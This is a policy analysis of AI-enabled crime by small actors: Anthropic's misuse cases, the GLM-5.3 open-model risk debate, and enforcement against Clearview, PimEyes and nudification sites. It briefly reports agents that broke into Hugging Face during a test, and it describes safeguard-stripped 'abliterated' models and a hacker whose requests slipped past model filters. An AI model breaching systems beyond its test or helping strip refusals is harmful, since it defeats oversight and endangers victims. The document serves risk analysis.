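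The hacktivist paid nothing for the computing because the campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, and the provider bills the customer for that use.

A third actor, a Russian speaker, had a history of breaking into hotel booking and financial platforms. After stealing about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, the actor sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million by ransoming or selling it. The actor later used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, each time with the same approach, which had already worked. The actor's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen attempts to do so failed.

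ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic banned several loosely connected people it suspects are affiliates. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. One intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The suspected affiliates also attacked software suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers, taking data belonging to roughly 200 organisations in one case and thousands in another.

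The fifth case is harder to classify because Anthropic calls it espionage, but it is unclear whether a government directed it. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments, and set up AI agents to search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One agent workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month that were not previously known. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the flaw-finding to two undergraduates, but Anthropic identified the students as two of several operators. One had been an intern at a security company.

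| Case | People and skill | Access to Claude | Victims | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | One actor; skill unknown | Rented | At least 17 organisations | Demands of $75,000 to $500,000 |
| Hacktivist | One person; a capable programmer | Stolen keys | At least 14 organisations, and the people in their records | No known demand |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Number unknown; experienced | Own access, then stolen keys | One large data theft; about 30 AI companies attacked | $1.5 million to $2.5 million sought |
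| ShinyHunters affiliates | Several people; mixed | Own access and stolen keys | Thousands of organisations, mostly through suppliers | Ransoms demanded, amounts unknown |
| Changsha group | Several people, two of them students; trained | Rented | About 50 targeted, at least three breached | No known demand |

The money column contains only demands. A demand costs nothing to make, so these figures are a poor guide to losses.

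### Labour and skill

The cases support a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Most of the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and fraudulent messages. AI did much of the work that used to need a team, including searching for targets, writing tools and sorting stolen data. Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

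That is strong evidence that a small group can now do work that once took many people. It is weaker evidence that the group needs less skill, because several of these people were already skilled. The hacktivist built a custom scanning tool and exploited a flaw that nobody had documented. Claude helped develop that attack, but outsiders can't tell how far the hacktivist would have got alone, because an incident, unlike the laboratory trials with novices, has no comparison group working without AI.

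A larger sample gives some idea of what less accomplished users do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 (67.3 per cent) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Orchestration means getting several AI agents to divide a job and carry it through. It is also a skill, but a person may learn it much faster than network security, and publicly available software already does part of it.

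So in data theft and extortion, the use assumption has failed for labour, though it may still partly hold for skill.

AI can supply text, but small groups still have to find an audience. In another case from 2026, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the stories, yet most drew little response from real people. Anthropic shut the operation down early, and it might have found readers if it had continued. But the result fits GPT-4chan and CounterCloud, whose makers could produce text far more easily than they could find an audience.

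### States and runaway agents

We can learn little about small actors from some of the largest recent incidents. At the end of October 2026, thieves stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the biggest such theft on record (Roberts, 2026, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*). The FBI blames North Korea. Security experts believe that the country's hackers use AI to research targets and deceive employees (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*), but this does not establish how much AI contributed to this theft. The amount stolen was also about 2,500 times the Russian-speaking extortionist's largest demand.

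Suspected Russian state spies ran the most extensive operation in Anthropic's 2026 collection, which targeted more than 20 organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it. Lone criminals could copy the method, but a state service also has salaried staff, years of practice and protection from arrest at home.

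In other incidents no person intended the attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help contain them. The break-in shows what such agents can do on real systems, but not how easily a criminal can direct them. The agents also belonged to one of the richest AI companies, not to a small group.

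### What gets reported

All five cases come from Anthropic, whose methods limit which cases it can find. Its investigations start from suspicious activity on Claude, tips from partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on private machines leaves no activity on Claude. Even if half of all AI-assisted break-ins involved downloaded models, a provider's records would consist almost entirely of break-ins that used rented models.

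The published cases are also exceptional. Anthropic describes them as its "most notable and novel" cases rather than typical misuse, so they mostly exclude failures and routine fraud. They cannot be used to calculate what share of would-be attackers succeed, and neither can the 832 banned accounts, since nobody knows how many attackers kept their accounts.

Stolen keys make even the provider's records misleading, because the requests appear to come from the legitimate customer. The keys are now valuable enough that people trade them. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Claude credentials to resell.

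Criminals went to considerable trouble to steal access to Claude when they could have downloaded an open model for free. This suggests that up to August 2026 many of them considered open models worse or less convenient. But the evidence ends at about the time Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3, and it excludes attackers who were satisfied with a downloaded model.

Commercial interests also affect the interpretation. Alarm helps security companies sell protection. The developer jyn acknowledges that Anthropic has a financial motive to warn people off open models, but thinks its warning about GLM-5.3 is right. Some supporters of open models have a financial interest too. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's position with that of Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models and whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips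 that run them.

Victims have reasons to keep attacks quiet. A company that pays a ransom, for example, seldom wants its customers to know. The published record therefore probably understates how many attacks there are, even though it exaggerates how capable a typical attacker is.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. A week later Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that if somebody had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with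 more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

Lambert also accused people who warn about open models of making a prediction that was about to be proved wrong. Some had used strong language. His examples in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) include the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Others had predicted something closer to what Lambert expected, so the dispute is partly about what the warnings meant.

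The opposing argument is that the most likely uses of open models are the hardest to notice. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tested Meta's models for cyber capabilities, made this argument about the previous version in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. The uses he lists include secretly finding unknown software flaws and using adapted open models to run long romance and investment frauds with little human supervision. A fraud victim would not know which model wrote the messages. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar break-in may take months to identify the people responsible and may never identify the model.

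How much the quiet period proves depends on how often investigators manage this. Suppose attackers carry out λ serious attacks a month with the model, and each has a chance q of public attribution to the model within the period. If the attacks are independent, the chance that nobody attributes any of them in t months is:

e^(−λqt)

The table assumes two serious attacks a month, starting from the release of the parameters in late August.

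| Chance of attribution per attack | No attribution by October 6 | No attribution by early December | No attribution after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 52% | 9% |
| 50% | 27% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

When Lambert wrote his first post, two attacks a month could easily have escaped notice, even if investigators had a 50 per cent chance of attributing each one. The lack of known attacks was therefore strong evidence against a wave of dozens, but weak evidence against a moderate increase. By December it is stronger evidence, but only if attribution is fairly common. Providers' logs help investigators trace attacks that used rented models. When attackers use downloaded models, investigators depend on seized computers or on mistakes, such as when a ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server and several passwords.

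### Attacks since October

In late October researchers disclosed several critical flaws in widely used software, including the web language PHP, and people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert wrote on October 30 that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software. He still distinguished between hard work for technology companies and the failure of public infrastructure.

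Disclosing a flaw is different from carrying out an attack with it. By October 26, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. Lambert also cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to attract visitors, which Lambert counts among the steps between a flaw and a disaster. That step is a real obstacle, but the skill it requires is common, since ordinary fraudsters persuade people to open links every day.

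On November 3 the security company Bitdefender described a ransomware attack on European schools in which a person did some of the work and AI agents did the rest (Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*). It was the first such case the company had investigated, which suggests either that these attacks were still uncommon or that investigators had failed to recognise earlier ones. Nobody has publicly tied the attack to GLM-5.3, so it is not evidence about that model. The same seems to be true of every other serious attack reported by early December.

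Defenders had also used the time before GLM-5.3 appeared. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Saxe, despite his warning about open models, discussed with ChinaTalk why AI has so far favoured defenders and why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never came. If defenders repaired the flaws in time, the absence of a disaster is a success for them and not evidence that the model was hard to misuse.

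In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep dangerous AI capabilities from malicious actors.

### Predictions that events could refute

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack might happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) bases them on a study of how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a failure has already happened and ask what caused it. Publishing the predictions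 before an attack makes them harder to reinterpret afterwards. They are useful for finding weak points now, but only an attack can test them, because years without one cannot show that they were wrong about the method.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A single AI-assisted attack far deadlier than earlier ones would be strong evidence against this forecast. *State of AI*, an annual report by investors, predicts an AI-enabled attack severe enough that NATO or the United Nations convenes urgently. This prediction is easy to check, but whether either body convenes depends on diplomacy as well as the damage, and a state rather than a small group could be responsible for the attack.

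None of these forecasts directly tests whether doing harm with a capability still takes scarce skill. For intrusion, the strongest evidence against the use assumption would be a series of convictions of people with no technical background who had used downloaded models to break into well-defended organisations. One such case could be due to luck or a badly protected victim. Ten a year in different countries would be hard to explain that way, particularly if evidence from seized computers showed that the model had done the technical work. A rise in the number of victims per attacker would show only that each attack took even less labour.

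The best evidence for the assumption would be police regularly finding capable open models on the computers of would-be attackers who had got nowhere, because something other than access must have stopped them. A low number of incidents is more ambiguous, because it could also mean that defenders were quick, that few people wanted to attack or that investigators missed the model's role. It would still put an upper limit on the true rate of attacks. By the formula above, if each attack had a 50 per cent chance of being attributed, a year without any attributed attack would make a true rate above one every two months unlikely, at the usual 95 per cent level. With a 10 per cent chance, the limit would be two and a half a month.

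Such counts work for crimes that happen often. For a biological attack, a single clear case of novices causing mass deaths with AI help would refute the assumption, while years without one would only weakly support it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts systematically write and refine scenarios of unprecedented catastrophes, and only then try to estimate their likelihood. This could reveal dangers that no incident report contains, though the estimates would depend on the scenario writers' judgement.

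## The enforcement record: what happened when authorities tried to stop small operators

Clearview AI is a fair first test of the accountability assumption because, if authorities can hold any small operator to account, they should be able to do so with this one. It has an address in New York, named directors and a product it advertises, while investigators know many of the attackers in the incident reports only by the language they write in.

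### The European fines

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to companies anywhere in the world if they monitor people in the EU. Four national regulators have fined Clearview for breaking it, and Britain's regulator has fined the company under the British version. The dates below are when the regulators announced their decisions.

| Country | Date | Penalty | What followed |
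|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in the courts |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid |

The EU fines against Clearview add up to €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom with the Italian outlet IrpiMedia, found that the company had paid none of this by April 2025 and had apparently not deleted Europeans' data. Six months later, the Austrian privacy group noyb said Clearview was still ignoring the regulators, and no payment has been reported since.

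Greek officials could not deliver their decision to Clearview AI. They sent it through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, which recorded in September 2024 that nobody from the company had collected it. Italy's regulator was still trying to notify Clearview three years after fining it, and one of its commissioners had asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that he hoped an American judge could enforce the decision once the company had received it. That hope looks optimistic. A 2021 study for the EU's privacy regulators, cited by Solomon, warned that many countries, including the United States, do not recognise foreign administrative penalties as binding, and no treaty obliges them to.

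Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It did not object to the Dutch decision in time and so lost the right to appeal. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) quotes a statement from the company's chief legal officer calling the fine "unenforceable", and it has not been enforced so far.

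The company has also said that it cannot delete French residents' data because a photograph does not reveal where someone lives. That is a reasonable objection to sorting billions of pictures automatically, but it does not excuse ignoring people who write in and identify themselves. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the board of EU privacy regulators, lists two unanswered requests from such people among the violations.

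Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers, who have European addresses. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they face penalties if they use it. Biometric Update notes that the company never fully launched in Europe. The European decisions have therefore probably limited searches of the database from Europe but done little to change whose faces it contains.

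The Dutch regulator told Solomon it was investigating whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where certain privacy violations are crimes. A conviction could expose Clearview's managers to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. Keeping the company's money in New York wouldn't protect them from that, but the complaint only asks prosecutors to act.

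### Britain's appeal

Clearview contested the penalty in court only in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) imposed it in May 2022, along with an order covering the data of people in Britain. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, upholding three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. The higher tribunal held that Clearview's processing is related to the monitoring of people in Britain and that serving foreign police forces does not put the company beyond British law.

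Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the questions before the judges, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO. If Clearview itself monitors behaviour, its appeal fails. If only its customers do, the judges must decide whether the company's work is closely enough related to their monitoring, and then whether a private contractor can claim the same protection as the governments it works for. Privacy International argues that only states can claim it.

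The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if the ICO wins completely, the ruling would establish only that it had the power to act. The case would return to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the fine was justified, and the ICO would then have to collect the money from an American company. More than four years have passed since the fine. The order to delete data could matter more than the fine, since Clearview has argued, as Burt reported, that complying might end its business. But a British court would have the same difficulty enforcing the order in New York.

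### What Illinois achieved

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that collects their face measurements without consent. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and courts can order the company to stop. Clearview cannot ignore an American court, so this law has had more effect on it than all the European fines.

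The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Act, and it had to let Illinois residents opt out. Biometric Update reports that the settlement also barred sales to state and local police in Illinois but not to federal agencies. Clearview had already told the Australian regulator that it served only governments, so the ACLU mainly turned a voluntary policy into one a court can enforce.

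A separate group of lawsuits sought money for nearly everybody in the database. The plaintiffs' lawyers found little to collect, and a retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides therefore agreed to give the plaintiffs the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth $51.75 million at a valuation of $225 million. Each Illinois resident would receive ten times as much as people in most states, and each resident of California, New York or Virginia five times as much.

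If every American were in the database and filed a claim, there would be about 726 million shares worth roughly 7 cents each. An Illinois resident would get 71 cents and a Texas resident 7 cents, before lawyers' fees. Payments would be larger if fewer people claimed, but nobody would be paid until Clearview was sold or went public, or a court-appointed official sold the stake or demanded cash.

The cash option was 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue after the settlement was approved in March 2025, and the official had to use it by September 2027. Biometric Update put the company's recurring revenue at $16 million a year when its founder stepped down as chief executive. At that rate, the option would be worth about $6.8 million by the deadline, less than a seventh of the headline figure.

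On July 13, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the Clearview AI settlement over how it divided the money, because nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would get a single share (Judge Hamilton, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, 2026). The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia had also objected that the settlement would not require Clearview to change its conduct, according to Biometric Update. The court rejected that objection because it found that the ACLU's earlier settlement had weakened the best claims for an order requiring such changes, and that a trial might have used up Clearview's assets before the company paid anyone.

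After six years of litigation, the plaintiffs still have no money, though they may negotiate a new deal. But Hamilton notes that when other states passed biometric privacy laws, Clearview extended its opt-out to them or stopped doing business there. The company seems to obey laws when the courts enforcing them can reach its assets.

### What a penalty can take

A fine works by making an offence cost more than it earns. For an operator with assets A, facing a fine F that the authority has a chance p of collecting, the expected cost is at most:

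p × min(F, A)

Regulators are less likely to collect a fine from an operator abroad, and they can collect less from one with little money. Suppose a company could pay at most €10 million and a foreign regulator has a 5 per cent chance of collecting. Fines of €20 million and €200 million would then have the same expected cost to the company, €500,000. Greek officials told Solomon that they imposed the maximum fine for its symbolic value and did not expect to be paid.

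Insolvency weakens domestic penalties too. In April 2026 the same appeals court ruled that the Illinois Act allows one payment per person instead of one for each time a company collects the data, even in cases already under way, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). If a million Illinois residents were in Clearview's database with five pictures each, the new rule could cut the minimum damages from $5 billion to $1 billion. The cut would make little practical difference to Clearview, because both sums are far above its value. If the company went bankrupt, the plaintiffs would join the other unsecured creditors, and whoever bought its assets might get the database.

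Under the same law, Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million, according to Hamilton. The accountability assumption held for these larger companies because they had money and a great deal of other business to protect.

### Police use

While European regulators were issuing fines, police use of Clearview grew. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* reports that the total number of police searches rose from one million to two million in about a year to mid-2024. Those figures come from the company, but government purchases also grew. Immigration and Customs Enforcement placed an order worth up to $1.1 million in September 2024, and a year later it signed the $9.2 million contract mentioned earlier. The US border agency's February 2026 agreement was small, at $225,000 for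 a year, according to BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*. In June 2026 Biometric Update also reported a purchase by US Army special forces and a State Department plan to buy licences for the Colombian police.

Clearview grew despite enforcement, but it might have grown faster with private customers and a European market. It lost the shops and banks that once used its product, and it was not yet profitable in early 2025. But its best customer is now the US government, which makes American help in collecting European fines less likely.

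### PimEyes moves

PimEyes, a face search engine that sells subscriptions to the public, has been harder to find. A German complained to Hamburg's privacy regulator in July 2020. In May 2021 the regulator of another German state, Baden-Württemberg, opened its own proceedings and warned that people's anonymity was at stake (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Gesichtserkennung*, 2021). The Hamburg regulator took more than five years to decide. It considered PimEyes' conduct illegal but only sent the company a letter, because PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not answer.

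Over those years the company's website had given its location as Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* argues that the regulator never checked whether any of these was true. With noyb's support, the complainant sued the regulator. MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026) dates the suit to April 30, 2026.

According to the lawsuit, a regulator could still freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against its Georgian managing director. None of these steps requires knowing where the company is registered. PimEyes told IrpiMedia that it only compares images and does not process biometric data, which is hard to reconcile with what the product does.

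IrpiMedia also found face search sites with anonymous operators who take payment in cryptocurrency. Regulators can identify Clearview but can't collect fines from it, and they have trouble locating PimEyes. They may not know whom to contact about these other sites.

### Laws on scraping and intimate images

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, regardless of the company's size or computing power. The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with Clearview's revenue of $16 million would therefore face at most about $1.1 million, far less than any of the GDPR fines Clearview has ignored. The penalties in the table were all imposed under older privacy laws.

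In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms can do this without anyone finding the person who made the image, but only after it has been published and the victim has learned of it. The removal rule doesn't cover a blackmailer who sends the image only to the victim.

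Other laws target the tools. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add AI systems that make such images to the AI Act's list of banned practices, with compliance due by December 2. The ban is too recent to have an enforcement record. Britain's government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudification tools, and British law already makes it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent.

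The cases brought so far have closed individual sites. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites under existing state and federal laws. Within a year, ten had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Britain's online regulator, Ofcom, fined another operator £50,000 in November 2025 for not checking users' ages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found 181 such sites in early 2026. These penalties are small for a trade of that size, though an operator who loses a domain name also has to win back customers.

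### Hosts, shops and suppliers

Small operators rely on a few much larger companies for servers, payments and file distribution, and regulators can usually find those companies. Amazon and Cloudflare provided services to most of the nudification sites that Indicator examined, and pressure from payment companies led one model-sharing site to ban adaptations that depict real people. Such suppliers can act against an operator without going to court or knowing the operator's real name.

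Hugging Face shows how much enforcement depends on whether the supplier wants to act. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that the platform listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse requests, in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Transformer reported in November that the number of models tagged as stripped of safeguards had passed 6,500 in July, and that the platform removed one in October.

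Hugging Face's written content policy prohibits harmful material such as sexual images made without consent. The company evidently does not count removing a model's refusals as a breach in itself, since it left thousands of openly labelled models in place. There is an argument for leaving them up, since security researchers use such models to test defences and novelists use them to write violent scenes. Many of the 6,500 are also probably variants of the same few originals, and some perform worse than the models they came from. But the tags let the company search the collection as easily as its users can, so it could at least review the most capable models first, instead of waiting for press reports as it did with the nudification files.

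Some sellers operate openly. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that a small start-up in Palo Alto, California, was selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards and advertising it for "offensive cyber" work that other models refuse. American courts could easily reach the company, but authorities who wanted to stop it would first have to identify a law it had broken.

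App stores can make developers identify themselves. According to Uren, apps on Google Play and six other Android stores have had to come from verified accounts since September 2026, and Google plans to extend the requirement worldwide in 2027. Verification doesn't prevent abuse, but it gives investigators a name to start from. Most nudification services now reach their customers through websites, which the requirement doesn't affect.

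Makers of synthetic DNA are a more promising control point for the gravest harms. Their product is physical, so the buyer needs a delivery address, and the seller can check the sequence ordered and the customer's reasons for wanting it. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. The 2024 American framework relied mainly on requiring federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen orders. Customers with other funding could buy from suppliers that don't screen, so screening protects best when every supplier has to do it. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory would also need controls. Screening has one advantage over moderating AI models, because no model, however widely copied, can supply the DNA itself.

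### Restricting the leading supplier

Authorities and companies can also try to restrict access to a capability where it first appears. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. Participants included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and dozens of other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model, and they found the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities mentioned earlier.

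Their head start lasted about 140 days, until Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3. How much protection that bought depends on how fast people repair flaws. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of H days, and each takes R days to fix and to install on users' machines, the share repaired before the head start ends is:

1 − R/H

Defenders would have closed 79 per cent of the flaws in time if each repair took 30 days, but only 36 per cent if each took 90 days, a common deadline for publishing a flaw. Installation is often the slowest part, and Anthropic does not control it. The calculation also assumes that attackers with GLM-5.3 would find the same flaws, which may be too pessimistic.

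In June 2026 (accounts differ on the exact date), the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its strongest models. Within days Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone in the world could download. In late June Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described the excitement over the Chinese model while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

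The order kept a real advantage out of foreign hands for some time, although the timing made it look futile. GLM-5.2 was not a response to the order, because developing a model takes months, and it was not a substitute for the models the order covered. In the tests described earlier, it was well behind even Mythos Preview at building exploits. About two months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, although it still trailed Mythos 5. A government that restricts the leading supplier can delay the spread of a capability, but how long depends largely on how quickly that supplier's rivals catch up.

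The delay matters less than how people use it. Project Glasswing chose users for the software they maintain and had them fix its flaws. Suspending access by nationality excludes criminals and spies abroad, but also the foreign companies and volunteers who maintain software that Americans depend on. One open-source security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to learn which attacks are coming, and feared that restrictions would leave defenders less able to anticipate them. Project Glasswing had a milder form of this problem, since hospitals and small software firms outside the programme had to wait for others to find the flaws in their software.

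Ordinary crime may not need the restricted models. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with two older commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten of his requests. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. The providers' safeguards failed partly because honest security testers make nearly identical requests, so a stricter filter would also have blocked their work. Researchers still identified the hacker because he had edited his CV on a server he was using for the attacks. Accountability in this case depended on his carelessness, and a more careful person using a downloaded model would leave much less evidence.

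### Displacement and partial deterrence

Operators and users often go elsewhere, as critics of enforcement point out. For example, users moved the banned models of real people to Hugging Face. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should put their effort into better security.

Uren's own account of police operations against cybercrime gives a reason not to abandon enforcement. Since 2024 the international police operation Endgame has seized the servers of criminal services that spread malicious software. In one action in June 2026 it took down 106 servers and domains, and Dutch police cleaned 14,971 infected websites. Many services return. Bumblebee, which installs malware on victims' computers, disappeared in May 2024 and was back by October, and two others returned within three and six months. But police struck Bumblebee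 again in May 2025. It had been out of action for about five months of that year, and its customers had to find another supplier and rebuild their methods around it. The security company Proofpoint, which Uren cites, also found that such raids make criminals distrust one another and restrict whom they sell to.

This kind of pressure works on services because they need servers, customers and a reputation, but it works much less well on files that people can download. Police can seize a nudification website every year and cost its owner money each time, but a person who has already downloaded an image generator no longer needs the site. Enforcement is therefore most useful while most users still prefer hosted services to running models themselves, as the criminals who stole access to Claude apparently did.

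Partial deterrence may also be worth having against rare catastrophes. In the earlier example, a thousand people each had a one in a thousand chance of misusing a technology catastrophically in a given year, which gave a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. If obstacles discouraged 700 of them, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because the people who give up at the first obstacle are seldom the most dangerous, and the obstacles also burden every honest researcher. Checking DNA orders hinders even determined attackers with little inconvenience to legitimate laboratories, while deleting one copy of a popular model from one website causes equally little inconvenience but stops almost nobody.
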